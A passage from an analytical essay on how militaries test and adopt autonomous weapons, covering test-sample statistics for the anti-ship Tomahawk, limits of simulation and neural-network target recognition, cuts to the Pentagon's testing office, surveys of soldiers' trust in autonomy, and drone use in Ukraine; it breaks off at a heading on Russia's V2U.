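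The formula also assumes that the trials resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred flights over the same desert on clear mornings provide much less evidence about performance in war than 300 independent trials across the range of wartime conditions would.

### Sixteen flights for the anti-ship Tomahawk

In 2016 the Navy was planning to turn the Block IV Tomahawk into the Maritime Strike Tomahawk. DOT&E said it needed 36 test flights to judge the new missile. It had to base that number on the requirements for the LRASM, because the Navy had written none for the new Tomahawk. The Navy might convert as many as 4,000 missiles, but it planned only a quick assessment, the kind that normally supports an early, limited deployment, which DOT&E judged inadequate.

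A year later DOT&E reduced the number to 16, assuming that the Navy would build a simulator for attacks on ships. The existing simulator modelled attacks on land targets, which look very different from ships to a seeker.

Success in all 16 flights would still be consistent with a failure rate as high as 17 per cent. With the original 36 flights, that limit would have been 8 per cent. The flights would also combine developmental and operational testing, so engineers might change the missile partway through, which would make the early successes weaker evidence of the final version's reliability.

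The upper limit that tests can place on the risk to neutral ships depends on how many the missile passes. Suppose the seeker passes five neutral ships on each of 16 test flights and ignores all 80. If the encounters are independent, it could still accept up to 3.7 per cent of neutral ships as targets, at 95 per cent confidence. In an area with seven neutral ships, roughly what the old anti-ship Tomahawk might have faced after a half-hour flight, it would have up to a 23 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If a datalink gives the missile a fresh position report five minutes before arrival, the area holds only 0.2 neutral ships on average, and the chance falls below 1 per cent. While the datalink works, it makes the missile more predictable than any affordable number of test flights could show it to be.

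The Navy fielded the anti-ship Tomahawk before it had a full set of test results. DOT&E's fiscal year 2024 review, *Tomahawk Weapon System (TWS)*, records no operational tests of the anti-ship version that year. The Navy still had no approved requirements for it and no test plan that covered it, and DOT&E had too little data to judge whether it was effective. The missile reached surface warships in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 as an "early operational capability", according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Authorizes Buy of 837 Anti-Ship Tomahawk Missile Seekers*. The Navy planned to reach initial operational capability in fiscal 2027 and to decide on full-rate production by fiscal 2029.

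The Navy may already have fired an anti-ship Tomahawk in war. Janes' *Iran conflict 2026* (2026) identifies a black Tomahawk launched from the destroyer USS Spruance as possibly that version, largely from its appearance. Naval News describes accelerated testing between the 2024 review and that launch, so the Navy probably knew more about the missile by then than the review reported. Still, the Navy put the missile on ships years before the production decision that a full test programme is meant to inform.

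### What a simulator adds

Simulation lets testers try combinations of weather, decoys and shipping that they could not stage on any test range. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible". But every virtual flight uses the same model of the world, so if the programmers left out the way waves reflect radar, that effect will be missing however many flights the testers run.

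Suppose a simulator shows one failure in 10,000 attacks, but there is a 5 per cent chance that it omits something that would make one real attack in ten fail. The overall risk is

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1 ≈ 0.005

or about one in 200, and more virtual flights would not lower it. Live flights would. A missile that fails a tenth of the time has only a 19 per cent chance of getting through 16 flights without a failure (0.9¹⁶). After 16 successes, Bayes' rule reduces the chance of the hidden flaw from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent, and the overall risk to roughly one in 900.

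The best argument for accepting 16 flights in place of 36 is that a small number of live flights can check a simulator for large errors, and the simulator can then cover the conditions between those flown. But so few flights are a poor check for small errors. A flaw that made one attack in a hundred fail would go undetected in 16 flights 85 per cent of the time.

Comparing a simulator with reality takes money and staff. DOT&E rejected only one test plan and one overall test strategy in fiscal 2025, both because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

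### Software that learns from examples

The original Brimstone compares radar returns with a library that engineers can inspect. A neural network learns from labelled examples, and nobody can list the rules it has learned. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, Cummings (2017) warned that such software is not guaranteed to recognise a pattern that was not in its training examples, even if the difference is slight. The image-recognition scores Cummings cited are now badly out of date, but even with better software, an average score on familiar images does not show how the software will handle unfamiliar ones.

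Testers cannot try an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. Ten conditions, such as weather, range, camouflage and viewing angle, produce 59,049 combinations if each has three settings. Testers can cover every pair of settings from different conditions in fewer than 20 trials, which works well when failures come from one or two conditions, such as fog at long range. But a neural network might fail only when five conditions coincide, and its designers may have no theory that predicts which five.

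Training data may also differ from the battlefield. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental program trained to recognise a missile seen from an oblique angle. When a different sensor viewed several missiles from almost directly above, the program was right about 25 per cent of the time, although its confidence score was 90 per cent, according to Defense One. An operator who relied on that score would have had little reason to intervene.

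Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* recounts a trial with US Marines. For six days, engineers from a Pentagon research programme trained a detection system to recognise people by having Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day, the engineers put the system in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system detected none of the eight.

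This is an official's anecdote about a prototype, and the system missed people rather than attacking the wrong ones, but it is still strong evidence of a large weakness. If the eight attempts were independent, a system that detected more than 31 per cent of Marines who were trying to evade it would have been unlikely to miss all eight. Eight attempts were enough to reveal the weakness because it was large and the Marines were looking for it. Testing the system on another thousand Marines walking upright would probably not have revealed it.

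An enemy will search for weaknesses in the same way. If software misidentifies vehicles in 1 per cent of ordinary situations, a random test will measure about that error rate, but an enemy who discovers what causes the errors can produce them every time. The 95 per cent limit no longer applies, because the enemy is choosing the situations. Teams hired to play the enemy will find only some of the situations a real one could exploit.

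Retraining a network to recognise a new decoy can change how it treats old targets, so 3,000 clean trials of one version do not establish a limit for the next. An army that updated its software every month and required the same evidence for each version would need about 100 trials a day. Engineers can rerun recorded data through each new version, which is inexpensive and catches many regressions, but the recordings contain only situations that have already occurred.

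Test results for learned software carry over poorly to new situations, so a military has another reason to restrict weapons that use such software to conditions like those in the tests.

### Guidance and the people who apply it

The US Department of Defense has issued some guidance on these problems: a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024, and a guidebook on developmental testing in early 2025. The department's testing office has since promised to overhaul its policies and manuals to support faster purchasing.

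Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it gives no figure for those thresholds. Without a figure, testers cannot work out how many trials they need. A maximum failure rate of 1 in 100 requires about 300 trials without a failure, while a rate of 1 in 10,000 requires about 30,000.

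NSPM-11's 120-day deadline for developing standard test methods passed on 3 October 2026. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, the methods go to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate". The agencies could therefore comply without publishing anything, and outsiders could not then tell whether the methods deal with adaptive enemies or retrained software. The memorandum also calls for plans for a dedicated AI test range.

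The office that oversees operational testing had shrunk by then. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its staff to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel. The reason given in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) was that redundant and non-essential work was slowing the delivery of weapons. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then rose to 45 by January 2026. Other counts of the starting number range from 82, which a defence official gave DefenseScoop, to 126, in the letter from Senator Warren's office.

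The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because the office merged some entries on its list. But under the directive, the office evaluates autonomous weapons only if it oversees them, and new types of weapon often reach troops through rapid purchasing routes. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route. The Warren letter quotes GAO's concern that the services might be using these routes to avoid operational testing.

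Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that GAO found the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". The remaining staff took on more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and for about two months had no access to a central store of test data that a contractor managed. Congress had asked the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a budget law, but the office had not reported by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

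The office judged 16 of 26 tests adequate in fiscal 2025, about the same proportion as in the previous nine years. But the cuts came two-thirds of the way through that year, when much of the testing had already taken place, so later figures will be more informative about their effect.

Those figures may be harder to find because on 30 July 2026 the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports. The Pentagon described this as a security measure, according to POGO, an American watchdog group that has reposted the documents. The reports were already unclassified, although an enemy could learn from the weapon faults they list. Without the reports, the public cannot compare what testers found with what the services bought.

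### Cheap weapons and evidence from combat

Advocates of small drones reply, reasonably, that a military can afford to test cheap weapons in huge numbers. Three thousand trials that each destroy a $1,000 drone cost about $3 million. The same number of LOCAAS munitions would have cost $90 million at the $30,000 price their designers hoped for, and 3,000 of the first anti-ship Tomahawks would have cost about $13 billion. Trials cost even less with reusable drones or with seekers carried under aircraft.

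Testing cheap weapons in large numbers largely solves the problem of sample size. It does less to vary the test conditions, because someone still has to supply the decoys, the civilian traffic and an enemy who learns. Frequent updates also erode the advantage, since each new version needs new trials. A low price also makes it tempting to skip the tests because a miss wastes little money, but the price has no bearing on the harm a drone does if it hits a bus.

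Combat can provide conditions that test ranges lack, including an enemy trying to defeat the weapon. The testing office now wants to use data from early versions of weapons that troops are already operating. It has treated combat as evidence before. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the office ended its oversight of the GBU-57 after the Air Force dropped 14 of the bombs on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and they worked as intended. Fourteen successes alone would leave a failure rate of 19 per cent possible, though the office also had data from earlier tests. The crews had chosen the aimpoints, and the United States had strong reason to examine the results closely.

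When a munition chooses a target after losing its datalink, its last pictures may never reach the operator, and investigators may never inspect the impact site. Records would then be missing disproportionately for attacks without operator control, which testers most need to study. A unit that counts confirmed hits and leaves out attacks with unknown results will overestimate how well its software chooses targets. Combat data also arrive only after the harm, so a military that relies on them is using the weapon before it can predict what the weapon will do.

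### Whether a poor result stops a purchase

DOT&E can reject a test plan and report its findings to Congress, but it cannot forbid a purchase. In fiscal 2025 it had enough data to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems of all kinds, and it rated four effective, four partly effective and three not effective. Over the previous nine years, 53 per cent were rated effective. If that rate had not changed, a result as low as four out of 11 would still happen by chance about one year in five, so it is weak evidence that weapons are getting worse. The ratings do show that unfavourable verdicts are common, although few systems are cancelled.

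The AARGM-ER, a successor to the HARM radar-hunting missile, is a typical case. FlightGlobal reports that one of the missile's three tests against simulated air defences in fiscal 2025 succeeded. Three tests establish little, since one success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1 to 91 per cent. The Navy delayed further tests while engineers worked on the faults, but still planned to declare the missile operational in early fiscal 2027, before the main operational trials.

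A bad test result can also restrict how a military uses a weapon. In 2004, DOT&E rated the Block IV Tomahawk missile effective but advised against using the new ability to control it after launch until the Navy had corrected faults found in testing. The Navy recommended introducing the missile anyway, with limits on tactics. The faults were in the operator control, so this recommendation is some evidence against the claim that militaries insist on such control. However, the missile was predictable without it, like earlier land-attack Tomahawks.

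The US Navy's drone boats are the closest thing to a recent case of failed trials stopping a purchase. In a test off California in July 2025, one boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software fault, another ran into its side and vaulted over it. One boat came from the American company Saronic and the other from its rival BlackSea. A few weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. According to a Reuters investigation carried in Dawn, *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on a combination of software failures and human error, including faulty communication between the boats' own systems and the separate software that steered them.

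The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology, then indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, a supplier of the control software. The timing suggests that the accidents were the reason, but the Pentagon did not confirm this. The Navy's drone-boat office also came under review, partly because the Navy had dismissed the office's admiral after a complaint and the deputy defence secretary doubted that some of the boats were worth their cost.

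The effort to buy drone boats continued after the accidents. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens a month, and Congress had just provided almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels. In 2026 American drone boats took part in strikes on Iran, and a Saronic boat rescued the crew of a crashed Army helicopter, according to the defence-acquisition newsletter *Headlines*.

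The boats' accidents were navigation failures, so they are only indirect evidence about weapons that select targets. Even so, the Pentagon treated unpredictable behaviour as a fault in one supplier's product, which it could replace, and it still wanted such boats. Demand for the Sergeant York did not survive tests that showed little improvement over existing guns. The Predator also failed operational tests, but there was still demand for it, and the Air Force deployed it.

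## What surveys and experiments with soldiers show

Soldiers may want a person in control of a weapon because they think only a person should decide to kill, however well the machine performs. Or they may simply doubt that the machine is reliable, in which case good test results should change their minds. A survey that describes weapons only as more or less autonomous cannot separate these motives, because people may assume that a more autonomous weapon is also less reliable. To separate them, researchers have to vary autonomy and reliability independently. Among the studies of military personnel described here, only Paul Lushenko's survey experiments do that.

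### Pilots who share the danger

The best-known study concerns aircraft that a person controls throughout. For *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) surveyed about 450 American troops who direct air strikes from the ground or help to spot targets. The survey, conducted in 2014 and early 2015, asked the troops whether they would prefer a crewed or a remotely piloted aircraft in various situations. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90 per cent chose the crewed aircraft, according to an earlier article on the survey quoted in *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). Strike controllers expressed an even stronger preference in the interviews, saying they would rather have one crewed A-10 attack jet than ten remotely piloted aircraft, as quoted in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and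 Howard, 2018).

Both kinds of aircraft have a pilot who can hold fire, so this is not a preference for operator control as such. The troops apparently wanted a pilot with "skin in the game". The think tank CNAS (2018) gave a more practical reason, which is that a drone pilot sees the ground through a narrow "soda straw" view and can miss context that someone in a cockpit would take in. Engineers can fix the narrow view, but a remote pilot would still not share the danger. The answer about the A-10s suggests that the view was not the whole problem, although the controllers may have assumed that a remote A-10 would have the same narrow view.

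Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. They expected experience with drones to build trust, but found no statistically significant effect. Troops who had directed an above-average share of their strikes with drones liked them slightly more, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.31). The share who preferred drones or had no preference was twice as high among troops with more personal contact with drone pilots, but this difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.11). The average respondent had directed only 20 per cent of their strikes with drones, so they could have missed a real effect.

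The researchers recruited participants by asking earlier participants for names, which can over-represent circles of colleagues who think alike. Anderson and colleagues, most of whom had flown or worked with drones, also object that many respondents were observers who are not certified to direct strikes. Their main argument is that troops in combat did not behave as the survey suggested. In the fight against Islamic State in Sirte, Libya, more than 70 per cent of strikes by Reaper drones were close enough to friendly forces to endanger them, some within 25 metres. Almost 90 per cent of the survey's respondents had said they would prefer a crewed aircraft in that situation.

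Drone crews have an interest in defending their aircraft, and a controller can use only the aircraft overhead. But the crews plausibly explain the choice by saying that even the smallest bombs crewed jets usually carry would have endangered friendly troops at that distance. If so, the controllers cared more about a small, accurate warhead than about a pilot who shared their danger.

### Working beside a robot

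Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, surveyed more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in early 2019. They described robots with four levels of independence and asked the trainees how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team with such robots.

When a person controlled every function, only 3.3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling. That rose to 6 per cent for a robot that could perform some pre-programmed functions by itself. For a robot that could make pre-programmed decisions to use force in predefined areas, 51.7 per cent were at least somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt call this robot semi-autonomous, but if it chooses its own targets within the area, it is an autonomous weapon under the American definition. A slim majority may therefore have accepted an autonomous weapon with tight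 limits, as we would expect if respondents cared about predictability.

Support fell furthest for a fully autonomous robot. The share of cadets who would not deploy with one was 48 per cent in the army, 50 per cent in the air force and 42 per cent in the navy, an average of about 47 per cent. Galliott and Wyatt call this a majority, which is true only if it includes some of the undecided. Thirteen per cent were fully willing to deploy with one.

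The cadets also rated possible benefits of autonomous weapons. Between 83 and 89 per cent considered it important to reduce harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians, while fewer than 12 per cent said the same of enemy combatants. Only 26.5 per cent rated lower costs as important. Because cadets do not manage a budget, this is weak evidence against cost as a reason for cancelling weapons.

Galliott and Wyatt varied only the robot's independence, so their survey does not show why cadets objected. A cadet who refused the fully autonomous robot may have objected to machines killing people or feared being shot by one. The survey is also getting old. Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025), in *Empirical Data on Attitudes Toward Autonomous Systems*, still drew on the academy's cadets and noted that data on how algorithmic combat affects military personnel remained limited.

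### Precision and autonomy as separate choices

In October 2023 Lushenko, a US Army officer and political scientist, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from whom the military will pick its future generals and admirals (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army uses in a large war against a peer, and rated their trust in each from 1 to 5. The survey randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its precision, its autonomy and the number of civilians it killed, so officers saw both precise and imprecise weapons, with and without human control.

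The effects below are averages across all other features, converted here from Lushenko's 0-to-1 scale to points on the original scale.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (points out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.44 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared by person and machine | −0.36 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of lowest | −1.24 |
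| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.20 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.36 |

Full autonomy lowered the officers' trust even though fully autonomous systems were no more likely than the others to have low precision. Doubts about precision therefore cannot fully explain why the officers wanted a person involved. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Another wanted accuracy above 95 per cent from any strike system without a human to hold accountable.

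But the officers trusted manually operated technology less than technology with shared control, so they did not simply want as much control as possible. Precision could also make up for autonomy. If the effects add together, officers would trust a fully autonomous weapon with maximum precision slightly more than a moderately precise one with shared control (0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08 points). This supports the idea that predictability and control are partial substitutes.

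Officers' remaining distrust of autonomy may reflect doubts about reliability rather than a principled objection. "Precision" meant few false targets, and an officer could accept that a system was precise and still worry about jamming, hacking or conditions that the testers never tried. The penalty for full autonomy was also clearest for strikes, where a mistake does the most harm. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) varied autonomy in experiments with the American public and measured trust in the system's reliability as a separate outcome. Using the same measure with officers would help show whether they take "fully autonomous" to mean "likely to fail".

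The sample was small. In *Trust but Verify*, an earlier article on the survey for the Modern War Institute, Lushenko says that nearly 100 officers gave more than 800 ratings and that they do not represent the US military as a whole. Lushenko's 2026 article presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decision-making, but they probably apply at least as well to weapons, because the officers rated a technology that an army was using in a war.

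In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 American university students training to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the war college officers did and were more willing to accept technology that misidentified targets, especially if it contributed a lot to the mission. A survey at one point in time cannot establish whether they will become more cautious with experience or stay more accepting because they grew up with the technology.

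### What a good test record changes

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined how people respond when told that a system has been thoroughly tested. The researchers recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could switch to it. The researchers said the adviser either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still going through it.

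Participants switched in 23 per cent of rounds overall, and the better description of the AI raised the rate of switching by only about 1.7 percentage points. People who already distrusted AI paid little attention to the description, and those with more trust responded to it more. The estimated chance of switching on the AI's advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with some, and 16 per cent for those with the most.

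These participants were members of the public, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the original sample who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested (8.5 per cent of the time, against 4.6 per cent), and whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference. The young civilians barely responded to either difference. The paper elsewhere gives the cadets' overall switching rate as 14 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, so the ratio between the two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves.

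The cadets were also better at rejecting bad advice. In the easier rounds, where they could check the answer themselves, they followed wrong advice from the AI an estimated 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians. This is encouraging for anyone who relies on an operator to catch a machine's mistakes, but about half of the advice was wrong, which gave the cadets more reason to stay alert than Patriot crews, whose system was usually right.

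Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably overstates how often soldiers fail to benefit from a good AI. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the cadets' total of 516 is almost exactly the number of easier rounds with any AI advice (236 × 5 × 0.44 ≈ 519). The AI would have agreed with the cadet's first answer in about half of those rounds, so the 45 per cent seems to include many people who kept an answer that the AI had confirmed.

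The West Point experiment is the best evidence here that a good test record makes future officers more willing to rely on a machine. The cadets always made the final decision, so it does not show that they would give up control. They were also volunteers, the civilians had taken part three years earlier, and mistakes had no consequences. The participants had only one sentence about testing to rely on, while a real soldier might also watch the trials.

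Some members of the public accept autonomous weapons more readily once they hear of the benefits. Galliott and Wyatt cite a 2016 study by Horowitz in which opposition among Americans fell from 48 to 27 per cent when they were told that the weapons would protect US soldiers and work better than remotely operated ones. Respondents heard about both advantages together, so performance alone may not have changed their minds.

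### A wrong decision in Afghanistan

Some soldiers say that no test result would be enough. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. Ramos gave permission to fire, and the platoon hit the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded.

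Ramos thinks AI that combined the reports and pointed out contradictions might have helped. But Ramos argues that a machine should never make the decision in close ground combat, because the problem there is judgment, not data or computing power. Ramos is more open to autonomous weapons at high altitude or on the open sea, where there is less to confuse them. This is partly an argument about predictability, though better software would not change the rule for close ground combat.

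One account is weak evidence of what soldiers in general want. People who write essays about autonomous weapons tend to have strong views, and other officers could draw the opposite lesson from the same event, because a person made the mistake despite having good information and a trusted team. No one can know what a machine would have done on that ridge.

### From answers to decisions

Most of this evidence comes from American and Australian personnel. Turunen and Keinonen, in *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, studied Finnish general staff officers, but cyberwarfare carries little risk of shooting the wrong person. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, about military AI, but these were members of the public. No comparable survey of Russian, Ukrainian or Israeli soldiers appears to be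 publicly available, although their armed forces have far more recent experience with autonomous weapons than Australian cadets do.

Distrust among cadets and junior officers could leave a weapon unused after a military buys it, but senior officers, officials and politicians decide what to buy, and they have other concerns. CIA's *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2026), a review of Macdonald and Schneider's later book on the history of American uncrewed weapons, notes that the book examines the influence of beliefs and service identity.

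Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers with the authority to approve a weapon may do so without trusting it. Competition is one possible reason. In a 2025 Gallup poll reported in Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025), 39 per cent of Americans supported developing AI weapons, rising to 53 per cent if another country was building them. The war college officers' trust, by contrast, did not depend on whether China or Russia had the technology. These results are compatible because people can want a weapon to match a rival's without becoming more confident that it will work.

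Most of these studies also don't specify the alternative to using the autonomous weapon. A cadet who refuses in a questionnaire to deploy with an autonomous robot does not have to consider who would do its job. In war, a commander whose unit is under artillery fire and whose datalinks are jammed may have to choose between a munition that picks its own target and no strike at all.

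## What militaries do in wartime

War is the hardest test of the claim that militaries adopt autonomous weapons only when they can predict and control them, because a military that waits for a weapon it trusts, as it can in peacetime, may lose soldiers in the meantime. Most of the recent evidence comes from Ukraine, where both armies jam each other's drones and can buy cheap computers that let a drone choose its own target.

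Many of the attack drones in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target by watching live video. CSIS notes that most drones fall or drift off course when jamming, terrain or distance breaks the datalink. A single FPV strike also takes three to six people, so both armies would have a reason to automate even without jamming.

### How jamming changes the choice

A drone is especially likely to lose its link to the operator in the last few hundred metres before its target. Soldiers often put jammers next to whatever they want to protect, and even without jamming, the drone may lose its signal when it dives behind trees or buildings.

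Suppose a pilot with a working link hits the target 70 per cent of the time, and the link fails in 60 per cent of attacks. If the drone crashes whenever it loses the link, the overall hit rate is 28 per cent (0.4 × 0.7). Suppose instead that the pilot can lock the drone on to the target before the link fails, and the software then hits the target in 60 per cent of the attacks in which the link fails. The hit rate rises to 64 per cent (0.28 + 0.6 × 0.6), and the unit needs an average of 1.6 drones per hit, down from 3.6.

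Locking on to a target involves a short loss of control. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres and the drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour, nobody can call off the attack for up to 18 seconds, and a civilian could move into the drone's path in that time. But the drone is still semi-autonomous and its behaviour fairly predictable, because a person has seen and chosen the target. A drone that searches for half an hour without a link is beyond anyone's control for 100 times as long, and it also selects the target itself.

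A fibre-optic cable can defeat jamming without this loss of control. The cable unwinds as the drone flies and carries commands and video between drone and pilot, so there is no radio signal to jam. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that fibre-optic drones have risen from about a fifth to 70 per cent of the Ukrainian National Guard's drone use. This is consistent with a preference for operator control, but it may just reflect the cable's reliability. The drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, so it cannot be used for strikes deep behind the front.

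### What is in use in late 2026

Drones in Ukraine use software for four different functions, and only full target selection makes a drone an autonomous weapon.

| Function | Who chooses the target | Use in the war |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | A person, before launch | Long-range drones and missiles |
| Target recognition | A person, after software points out candidates | Routine in Ukraine |
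| Final guidance | A person, who locks the drone on | Widespread on both sides |
| Full target selection | The drone | Russia, in limited numbers; Ukraine, in tests and a few reported strikes |

Russia's Geran attack drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images (Murdoch, 2026, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*). The land-attack Tomahawk used this method in the 1980s, but the equipment is now far smaller and cheaper. AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian study of Russia's long-range weapons, puts the weight of the control unit in Russia's Kh-101 cruise missile at about 20 kilograms. A computer the size of a credit card now does the same job in a drone. If a person chose the coordinates the drone attacks, this software makes the drone more reliable without letting it choose the target.

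Recognition software marks possible targets in the video. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (Скубей, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet RT, reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian presidential adviser who studies Russian drones, said Russian software can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon. Recognising a rifle does not show which army its owner belongs to, so such software could be accurate and still cause friendly fire.

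Final guidance takes over after the pilot has chosen a target. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a *New York Times* investigation, reports that as of August 2026 this was the only stage of an attack in which either army used machine vision at scale.

### How often the drones hit

Published hit rates for drones in Ukraine come from different kinds of sources. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the British think tank RUSI gave an estimate in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War* (2025). Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer who flew FPV drones in Ukraine, published his team's record in *War on the Rocks* in 2025. Max Makarchuk, who led AI work at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, spoke to Reuters in 2024. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* compares drones with and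 without automated navigation. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, published by the Ukrainian government-run outlet UNITED24 Media, gives a figure for interceptors, which are drones that ram other drones.

| Source | Piloted by hand | With AI assistance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watling and Reynolds | 20–40% reach the target | – | Researchers' estimate |
| Jajcay | 43% of flights | – | One team's record |
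| Makarchuk | 30–50%; as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80% | Official's estimate and forecast |
| CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | Analyst's estimate |
| UNITED24 Media | – | Up to 95% (interceptors) | Photo caption without a source |

Only Jajcay's figure is a count, and it depends heavily on which missions are included. When he included missions that his team had to decline because of weather, faults or jamming, the success rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent. The high figures for AI-assisted drones might be inflated in the same way if units use these drones mostly in good conditions. No public trial appears to compare the same drones with and without the software under the same jamming.

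If software raised the hit rate from 15 to 75 per cent, a unit would need 1.3 drones per hit instead of 6.7. Even if the software doubled the price of each drone, the unit would spend less than half as much per hit. An increase from 15 to only 35 per cent would still justify doubling the price.

None of these figures measures how often attacks hit the wrong target. If a pilot mistakes a Ukrainian vehicle for a Russian one and hits it, the strike adds to the hit rate unless someone later discovers the error. The figures are therefore evidence about reliability and explain why units want final guidance, but they do not show whether a drone could safely choose its own targets.

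### Why Ukraine usually keeps a person in the decision

Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article says that Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how formal the prohibition is. Soldiers interviewed for Radio Europa Liberă's *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* in October 2026 said that people still decide whether to attack.

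Ukrainians cite the risk of friendly fire as one reason not to let weapons fire automatically. Ukrainian and Russian forces use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles and often fight at close range, which increases that risk. DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes a gun turret that detects and tracks people automatically but does not fire automatically. Its head told the BBC in 2025 that the company could enable automatic firing, but first needed more experience and feedback from ground forces to know when it was safe.

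Other Ukrainians have stressed the need for speed. Lieutenant Colonel Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the drone unit Aerorozvidka, told the Associated Press in early 2023 that people could not process information and decide as quickly as machines. Military leaders prohibited fully independent lethal weapons at the time, but Honchar left open the possibility of using them, saying Ukraine had not crossed that line "yet".

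Ukraine may have used weapons without operator control the following year. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told *New Scientist* that ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions near Bakhmut with instructions to attack whatever they detected and no link to an operator. Pilots later flew other drones over the area and found that the quadcopters had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. If this is accurate, the Ukrainian unit could neither watch nor stop the weapons it used, which counts against the claim that operator control is necessary for adoption.

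The strike is weaker evidence against a need for predictability. The unit could not foresee which soldiers the drones would attack, but it sent the drones towards Russian positions, where it presumably expected few people other than Russian soldiers. UNITED24 Media calls the account of one engineer, Kokhanovskyy, the only evidence that weapons of this kind have killed soldiers. About three hits from ten drones would also be no better than many pilots achieve.

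Ukraine has since gone further. Meduza reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said in July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing drones in Crimea that select their own targets. Ukraine has no front line there, so the tests pose little risk to its own troops, although civilians live throughout the peninsula. The location suggests that the risk of friendly fire is an important reason Ukraine holds back elsewhere.

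Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, considers the human decision largely an illusion, because operators are under pressure to defer to the machine. The objection is serious when software proposes the targets, as the Patriot accidents showed. It applies less to an FPV drone pilot who finds a vehicle on the screen and locks on to it, because the pilot chooses the target before the software acts.

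### Russia's V2U

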